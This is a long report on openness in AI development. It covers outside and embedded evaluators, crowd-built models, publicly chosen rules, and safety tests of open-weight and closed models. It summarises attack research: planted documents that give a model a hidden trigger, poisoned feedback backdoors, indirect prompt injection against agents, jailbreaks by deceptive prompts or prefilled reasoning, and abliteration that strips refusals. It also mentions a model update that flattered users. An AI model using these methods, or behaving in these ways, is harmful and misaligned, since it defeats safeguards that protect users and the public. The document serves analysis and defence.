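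Rivals can also test each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Anderson would probably have approved, since he thought a vendor's rivals found flaws that its paid evaluators missed. But both companies had to agree to the exercise.

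### Embedded evaluators and who sets their terms

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as July's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could examine unfinished models and check whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but its point about timing seems right.

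In September Amodei said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They were also discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

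Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it removed anything major. Both companies keep a good deal of power, because the details they consider secret may be the ones readers need to judge the risk.

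Outside reviewers can face narrow terms, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that after an incident, outside investigators typically have only a system's inputs and outputs, and need the owner's cooperation to examine anything more.

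On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the assessors were good choices but complained that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

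### What publication adds

A company can give outsiders every kind of access that the experiments found useful. It can also show them things that the finished weights would not reveal, such as earlier versions, internal test results and the behaviour of its monitoring. A well-chosen team inside the company with enough time could find more faults before release than members of the public who can only download the weights.

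The company can't easily provide review that doesn't depend on its permission. It chooses the evaluators and can end the arrangement, and other researchers largely have to trust the results. With open weights, a second team can rerun the first team's tests later or look for something the company never thought to ask about. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, criticise testing by closed, commercial developers for its lack of participation and accountability. They add that testing can't guarantee safety, and that it gives even less assurance for published models because users can fine-tune them afterwards.

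Open models also help people learn how to audit closed ones. The sandbagging game and AuditBench used versions of Llama, and the lie-detection experiment used four open-weight models from different companies. Outside researchers could hardly have run these experiments on models they could use only through an interface, because they needed to plant faults or compare every level of access. Companies that keep their own models closed can use the results. Such research doesn't require companies to release their most capable models, since Llama 3.3 was well behind the leading models when Sheshadri and colleagues used it.

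## Models, data and rules built by crowds

Most of the evidence about openness in AI concerns people who inspect a model that one organisation built. Fewer projects have let crowds help build AI by writing training examples, lending computers, choosing rules or voting on which model is better. "Crowd-built" overstates the crowd's role in several of these projects, because a few people usually made the main decisions. The developers also tested the systems' abilities much more thoroughly than their safety.

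### Volunteers who supplied data and code

BLOOM, released in July 2022, is still the largest of these models, with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries signed up for BigScience, the year-long workshop that built it, and Hugging Face coordinated them. They split into about thirty working groups on topics such as data, model design, evaluation and the licence. Speakers of each language picked its sources and adjusted the filters that removed junk text. But a small engineering team ran the training, which took about three and a half months on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer.

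BigScience's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports tests for social stereotypes in English and French. The group didn't train BLOOM to refuse dangerous requests, relying instead on the list of forbidden uses in its licence. In HELM, a comparison run by Stanford University, BLOOM performed about as well as the original GPT-3, a company model of similar size from 2020, and worse than newer company models. But HELM tests mostly English, while BLOOM's builders spread its training across 46 human languages.

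OpenAssistant (2023) crowdsourced the example conversations and ratings used to fine-tune an assistant, which companies usually pay contractors to produce. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. They also rated each other's messages for quality and ranked alternative answers, and moderators removed bad material. LAION, the German non-profit that ran the project, had earlier published a dataset of web images in which researchers later found illegal images.

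The volunteers were numerous but not typical of the public. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) reports that 89% of survey respondents were men and that the median age was 26. It also warns that some volunteers contributed far more than others and that unsafe messages may have got through, and it recommends the models only for academic research. An early version of the paper said that people preferred an OpenAssistant model's answers 48.3% of the time when compared with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, nearly a tie, but the revised version's abstract omits this result. The volunteers hadn't built the underlying models, which came from EleutherAI and Meta.

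Marin, an open lab that grew out of Stanford, is the nearest current equivalent to BigScience. It invites anyone to try a new dataset, training method or evaluation, records its experiments as public GitHub issues, and publishes its code, data and mistakes as it goes. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion parameters on Google's chips. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), only one person kept the run going on most days.

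During that run, the model's error repeatedly spiked and then recovered. Outsiders following the run gave plenty of advice, but they disagreed. According to Marin's retrospective, some thought the run was doomed, some hedged, and others found the spikes acceptable. The team carried on at first, then changed the model's design partway through when the spikes got worse. Torvalds's distinction between finding a problem and understanding it seems to apply here, because everyone could see the spikes but the crowd couldn't tell the team what to do about them.

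Marin's developers reported that the finished model beat OLMo 2 32B and came close to Qwen 2.5 32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released a year earlier. They published it as just a text predictor, without training it to refuse requests.

### Training on other people's machines

Several companies have also tried to crowdsource the computing. In a data centre, thousands of chips exchange results after every training step, and home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at typical home upload speeds, the standard method would take 5,000 years to train a model like the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.

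The company Covenant AI got round this by making the exchanges less frequent and much smaller, as *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each participant keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The participant's software then calculates how the weights have changed, sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, and saves most of the remainder for the next round. Everyone averages the accepted changes, so all the copies match again. The exchange takes about 70 seconds.

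Anyone could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined at some point, though no more than 20 had their work counted in any one round. Most hobbyists could not have taken part, because Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Participants were paid through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

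A program called Gauntlet evaluates contributions, because each consists of millions of small changes to weights that no human could usefully read. It applies a participant's changes to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. It also checks that the changes help more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text, which catches people who copy someone else's work. The system then rescales the accepted changes so that no participant can dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted changes, and about 17 of these submissions went into the model. These checks should catch idle or careless participants, but they might miss changes that improve the model's predictions and also plant a hidden behaviour.

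Pluralis Research came closer to using ordinary people's computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Pluralis split the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine only one. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the training stayed close to a reference run in a data centre. But Pluralis ran the gatekeeper that verified each machine's software before admitting it. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the results, because a contributor who disappeared mid-round could have spoiled the round.

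Avraham and colleagues want to go further and make it impossible for anyone to extract the complete weights, so that the model's value stays with its contributors. A crowd would then have built a model that outsiders couldn't inspect any more closely than they can inspect Claude. (In this run Pluralis's machines saved copies of the stages, so the company could presumably have put the whole model together.)

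It is also unclear how much power participants have over the networks they join. In April 2026, a month after publishing its model, Covenant AI quit Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's shared governance "decentralization theatre" and alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves really controlled the network and had cut off payments to Covenant AI's part of it (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves responded on X without addressing the claims, so only Dare's account is available. Covenant AI chose the training data, the model's design and the changes of plan during training, so the people who supplied the chips had little say over the model, whoever controlled the network.

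The table compares the main projects. The last column names the company model or other reference that each project roughly matched or fell short of.

| Project | Parameters | Contributors | Who or what checked contributions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | Over 1,000 researchers | Working groups | About level with GPT-3 (2020) |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 12 billion and up | Over 13,500 volunteers | Other volunteers and moderators | Near GPT-3.5 in one early test |
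| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Approved participants only | Prime Intellect | Below Llama 2 7B (2023) on most tests |
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | Anyone can propose experiments | Marin's team | Close to Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70 paid participants | Gauntlet | About level with Llama 2 70B (2023) |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | Pluralis's software | Close to its own reference run |

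Lidin and colleagues ran the tests behind the comparisons for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, Llama 2 70B 65.6% and INTELLECT-1 32.7%. Consilience 40B, an unfinished model from Nous Research that also admitted only approved participants, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. The models had different training data, so the scores don't show how much ability a model loses by being trained over the internet.

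Lidin and colleagues' results tables cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests. Avraham and colleagues set out to study whether training converged, how fast it ran and how machines joined, not whether the model refused such requests. After the crowd had finished, Covenant AI alone did the fine-tuning that turned its model into a chatbot. That stage normally includes refusal training, so a safety test of the chatbot would reflect Covenant AI's work more than the crowd's.

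### The distance to the frontier

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word). Covenant-72B had about 73 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 calculations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest company models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was still in training at the time, but its total falls within that range. Companies have released newer models since.

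Jack Clark makes the same comparison in chips in *ImportAI 449*. Covenant-72B was trained on about 160, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such projects, but the number for Covenant-72B follows directly from Lidin and colleagues' figures. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was about as capable as a model Meta released in July 2023.

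The computing gap between decentralised and frontier training runs has been shrinking. Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so a thousandfold gap would close in roughly five years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will and doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up this decade, though volunteer science projects and cryptocurrency networks suggest it could grow another 30- to 3,000-fold. Prime Intellect trained a later model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

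For now, crowds can't build models that rival the best company ones. Decentralised training could still make accountability harder, because proposals to monitor AI often assume that large training runs need large data centres, which governments can find.

### Rules chosen by the public

The experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison than any of these models, because it changed only who chose the rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave and trained a model on their answers.

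Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", starting with 21 supplied by the researchers, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and things that a written rule couldn't achieve.

Software sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. That is below the cut-off of about 0.72, even though nearly 80% of all voters agree. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's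 own rules. They then merged statements that overlapped and reworded them as instructions.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Either opinion group can block a rule under the scoring method, which partly answers the objection. But the method doesn't protect people whose views don't form a group of their own. If 5% of each group strongly objects to a rule and everybody else agrees, the rule scores 0.90 and easily passes.

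Anthropic then trained two models, one with the public's rules and the other with its own published rules. Everything else was the same, including the earlier training data, the number of steps and the random seeds. Both were trained by Anthropic's usual method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and picks which of two answers fits a principle better. Its choices become training data. The two sets of rules overlapped by roughly half. The public's rules emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour than banned bad behaviour.

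The public's model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. It performed about as well, scoring 72.3% against 72.4% on MMLU and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. It reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give a political opinion. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

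Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness between the two models. On safety, one model scored 0 and the other 22, a barely statistically significant gap that means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model the raters considered safer.

So public rules probably reduced bias, with no measurable loss of ability. The effect on bias is uncertain because there was only one model of each kind, and training the same pair again with different random seeds might have narrowed the gap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not show that either model obeyed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The rules could also conflict, and the researchers left the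 model to resolve those conflicts.

The participants weren't a perfect sample of the public either. The researchers balanced them by age, sex, income and region but couldn't balance them by race, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Nobody outside the United States took part.

Later experiments have mostly collected advice for companies. Anthropic added one principle from the public's list, on respect for disability rights, when it trained Claude 3 in 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with its existing rules, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others. PRISM, a separate research project, recorded how people's preferences differ by having 1,500 people from 75 countries rate conversations with 21 models.

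In each case a company can decide which of the public's views to use. François and colleagues favour open development partly because it could bring more cultures into safety work. They also say that one of the remaining gaps is that the people most affected by AI have too few ways to take part.

### Planted documents and false feedback

Open contribution also lets in people who want to do damage. The hostile contributor to XZ Utils first had to win the maintainer's trust, but someone who wants to poison training data may only need to get documents into it.

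In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with a few planted documents that taught the models to produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

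If an attacker needs the same number of bad contributions however large the dataset is, a bigger project is no safer. A project with 100,000 honest contributors would be as exposed as one with 1,000, and more people might have a chance to slip something in. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, in which case a bigger project would be safer because honest contributions would dilute the bad ones.

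The behaviour in the study was deliberately harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers didn't establish whether the same number would work on much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. But Spelda and Stritecky point out that testing before release can't reliably reveal poisoning, because a poisoned model may behave well until its trigger appears.

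Companies are also vulnerable to poisoned data, because they too train on public web pages that anyone can write. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of two popular image datasets for about $60. Companies and fully open projects can both filter their data. A company can keep its filters secret, while an open project lets outsiders search the data but also lets attackers study its filters. Neither has an easy way to find 250 bad documents among billions without knowing what they look like.

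False feedback can also do damage. Many developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Spelda and Stritecky note that raters may give wrong or inconsistent ones by accident, out of malice, or because the comparison is difficult. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found this kind of training fairly resistant to attack, because an attacker had to corrupt around one rating in twenty to plant a lasting hidden behaviour. That would be hard in a project like OpenAssistant, which has hundreds of thousands of ratings, but easier in a small one. Hilel and colleagues (2025) got a model to absorb invented facts through a single user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The two experiments trained models in different ways, so the amount of false feedback needed apparently depends a lot on the set-up.

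Company chatbots collect such votes from millions of users, so closed models are vulnerable to this too. Even honest votes can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said its new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed.

### Voting for the best model

Crowds also rank finished models. The best-known ranking is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates ratings from all the votes. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a voter prefers A is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

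The idea has advantages over a fixed exam because anyone can vote, the questions keep changing, and voters don't know which company they are helping. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that large companies had ways to do better in the Arena that others mostly lacked.

One was private testing, which let companies enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Choosing the best result raises the published score even if the versions are equally good, because each rating contains some luck. With 27 equally good versions, the luckiest will on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. If the standard error is 10 points, that adds about 20 points.

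Companies with popular models also received more of the voters' questions and choices. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test of similar questions. A model tuned this way gets better at pleasing Arena voters but may not get better at anything else.

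The Arena's operators disputed several of the figures. They said that private testing was open to every developer, and that helping companies find the version people prefer was part of the point. Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticised. But the operators didn't deny that private testing took place. Meta had already been embarrassed after April 2025, when it entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. That version took second place, while the downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth.

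Even a fair vote would measure only part of trustworthiness. Voters can tell whether an answer is clear and friendly, but they often can't tell whether it is true, and they tend to favour longer answers with more formatting. In 2024 the operators began publishing ratings adjusted for length and style. A voter who sees one pleasant answer also can't detect hidden behaviour like that in the poisoning experiments. The Arena became a company in 2025 and now sells evaluation services to AI developers, whose models it also ranks.

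## Safety tests of open-weight and closed models, before and after modification

Safety testers ask models to do harmful things and count how often they comply, whereas Chatbot Arena voters choose the answers they like. In one large recent comparison, open-weight models complied far more often than closed ones. But the open-weight and closed models also differed in age and probably in size, and the closed models may have had filters around them. Critics of open weights worry most about copies that somebody has altered since release, and the original model's score is a poor guide to how those copies behave.

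### Models as released

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models controlling a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as orders to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medication, or show a patient's records on the television. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

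The closed models didn't get their lower rates by refusing everything. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one, and the models refused 11.9% of these on average. Models that refused more of the harmless instructions were no better overall at refusing the harmful ones. Some closed models were overcautious, though. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused a third of the harmless instructions.

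*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as email and payment systems. It concluded that agents built on open-weight models are easier to misuse through direct attacks, in which the user tries to make the agent do harm. In an indirect attack, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The table shows how often each kind of attack fully succeeded and how often the agent completed ordinary tasks. The framework is the software that connects the model to its tools.

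| Framework | Model | Weights | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.0% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 26.9% | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 47.9% | 55.7% | 87.0% |
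| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |

The conclusion about open-weight models depends on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The only other open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better under direct attack than both closed models in the same framework, partly because it was such a poor agent that it often failed at malicious tasks it had agreed to do. DeepSeek did 21 points worse than GPT-5.2 in the same framework, but GPT-5.2's score changed by 20 points between the two frameworks, so the choice of framework mattered about as much as the choice between these two models. Chen and colleagues had also refined the attacks against GPT-5.1, which may have made them more effective against other OpenAI models. Under indirect attack, a closed model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the worst result.

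A study from November 2025 found no systematic advantage for proprietary models, and larger differences between providers.

Government testers have concentrated on the strongest Chinese models. In July, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to build working cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. However, it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI isn't a neutral party, since its government was considering a ban on leading Chinese models later that month, but it did report results in GLM-5.2's favour.

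### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Newer models tend to be safer, whoever makes them. In the hospital test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, about the same as the worst open-weight models. But closed models also did better than open-weight models of the same age, so age doesn't explain the whole gap.

Size is harder to rule out. The open-weight models in the test ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally did better. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so Nakao and Takemoto couldn't adjust for it. Google makes both kinds, which allows a comparison within one company. Its closed Gemini models averaged 28.0% and its open-weight Gemma models 64.4%. But Gemma models are small (the ones Nakao and Takemoto name have 1 to 27 billion parameters), so we still can't tell how much of the difference is due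 to size.

The open-weight group also appears to include 14 medical versions of other models in the group. Counting a model and its variants separately makes the sample look more varied than it is.

Providers also put different amounts of effort into safety. Among closed models, Claude averaged 13.5% and OpenAI's GPT models 36.9%. Among open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen averaged 63.4% and Meta's Llama 80.7%. Nakao and Takemoto found that age and size accounted for almost all the differences between open-weight families. If so, effort explains little of those differences, but they compared only four families and call the result suggestive.

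Nakao and Takemoto also tested the two kinds of model under different conditions. They reached the closed models through their owners' interfaces, which may screen requests, and ran the open-weight models on their own computers without added filters. A hospital that downloaded a model could add filters, so the test may exaggerate the gap between two properly built products. The hospital would need to do more than remind the model to act responsibly, though. When the researchers added such reminders to the instructions for the 17 worst models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

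The main limitation for the argument about crowds is that companies built nearly all these open-weight models. In the hospital test, the base models came from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The two in the agent test came from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and those CAISI tested came from Z.ai and Moonshot. The scores therefore compare companies that publish their weights with companies that don't, and provide almost no evidence about whether a crowd would build a safer model. BLOOM and Marin 32B would probably do badly on such tests, but only because their developers didn't train them to refuse.

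### What people can do with downloaded weights

Refusal training changes how a model responds without erasing what it learned before. Someone who has the weights can often restore the old responses by fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples of complying with requests it would refuse. They can also edit the weights directly to weaken the internal pattern associated with refusal, a technique called abliteration.

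Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist removal by fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, measure this resistance in training steps, each one round of adjustments to the weights. Fine-tuning has repeatedly undone leading safeguards within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps, but the best lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Even a few thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have mostly hidden it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

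People can also damage safeguards without meaning to. Developers fine-tune medical models to improve their accuracy on medicine, and in the hospital test this reduced violations in only 7 of 14 cases. Several models, including Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, were more likely to carry out harmful instructions than the general models they came from.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for them to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled, and that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

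Users also get past closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to weaken refusals. But the model's owner can watch for this and intervene.

A downloaded model can run on someone's own computer without contacting its developer, so the developer doesn't see the questions or answers. Some developers put identifying marks in a model's output or weights, but users can switch off many of these or remove them with further training. Developers also can't make anyone install a better version. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but it couldn't have withdrawn downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

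Copies also spread quickly. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. By 2 September the model had 94,403 downloads and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, had 441,348, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Some were probably repeat or automated downloads, but even a few hundred independent copies would make a recall hopeless.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

A month later, Anthropic published its own tests of the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argued that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, much as Claude Mythos Preview could, but that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that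 the company is also considering a stock market flotation.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were similarly able to attack software. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in none.

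Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one session in which GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another session, the researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it built a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. In June, Anthropic had estimated that similar work with Mythos cost about $2,000 per attack. Almost anyone could afford $20.40, but the targets were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the price has fallen a hundredfold.

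The unmodified GLM-5.3 refused plainly worded harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. But a deceptive prompt got past its safeguards 64% of the time, and writing the start of its reasoning worked 92% of the time. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques succeeded 64% to 100% of the time, and that none of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. After abliteration, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the Flash version 14%, while the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

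Comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude is a little unfair as a test of the models alone, since Anthropic's whole service was presumably protecting Claude. But an attacker choosing between the two faces that same difference in protection.

An independent assessment, which CAISI had published on 17 September, supports part of Anthropic's case. Fasano and colleagues quote it as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The figures on safeguards come from Anthropic alone, but anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and check them. They can't do this for Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

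Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic's abliteration result was no surprise, because altered models are already common on Hugging Face, often for legitimate security testing. That is true, but an altered copy is more dangerous when the underlying model is more capable. Tom's Hardware also objected that GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about ten of the best consumer graphics cards. This would stop a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal group that can rent computers. The Flash version presumably needs much less computing power.

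### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

One reply to the critics is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so society gets some warning before everyone has a new ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyberattack ability by finding which earlier closed models GLM-5.2 matched. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The table also includes results from CAISI and Anthropic.

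| Open-weight model | What testers measured | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Longer simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Attacks on a browser (Fasano and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |

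These gaps are measured from one announcement to the next. Companies use new models internally before announcing them, so open-weight models may be further behind the best existing systems than the table suggests. The announcement is still the right starting point here, because the public gets no warning until a company reveals what its model can do.

Mozilla's paid staff quickly fixed the flaws Mythos found in Firefox, so the four-month lag was long enough for them. It was too short for the volunteer maintainers who were still working through Anthropic's reports in November. So the lag helps organisations with staff ready to use the time much more than it helps others.

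The warning period may also get shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead and trained their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks. If only the leaders slow down, the followers will catch up. The argument is also awkward for supporters of openness, because it makes open release safer only while someone else keeps a better model closed.

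### Marginal risk and help for defenders

Supporters of open weights also say that critics should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. That is the right principle for measuring risk. Under it, the hospital scores can't settle whether those models are dangerous to publish, because a weak model that complies with every request may still be useless to a criminal.

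Whether the release of GLM-5.3 added to what criminals could do depends on which models it is compared with. Criminals couldn't simply sign up for Mythos Preview, and the other open-weight models that Anthropic tested failed every task on its harder test, where GLM-5.3 succeeded four times. That is thin evidence, but together with CAISI's assessment it suggests that the release did add to criminals' abilities. The next open-weight model of equal ability will add much less, because GLM-5.3 is already available.

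Judging releases one at a time can also miss risk that accumulates. Suppose each new open-weight model allows 5% more successful attacks than the one before. Each increase is small, but after ten of them the number of successful attacks is 63% higher. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers review the cumulative trend. They also say that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools, so people on both sides often argue about marginal risk without having measured it.

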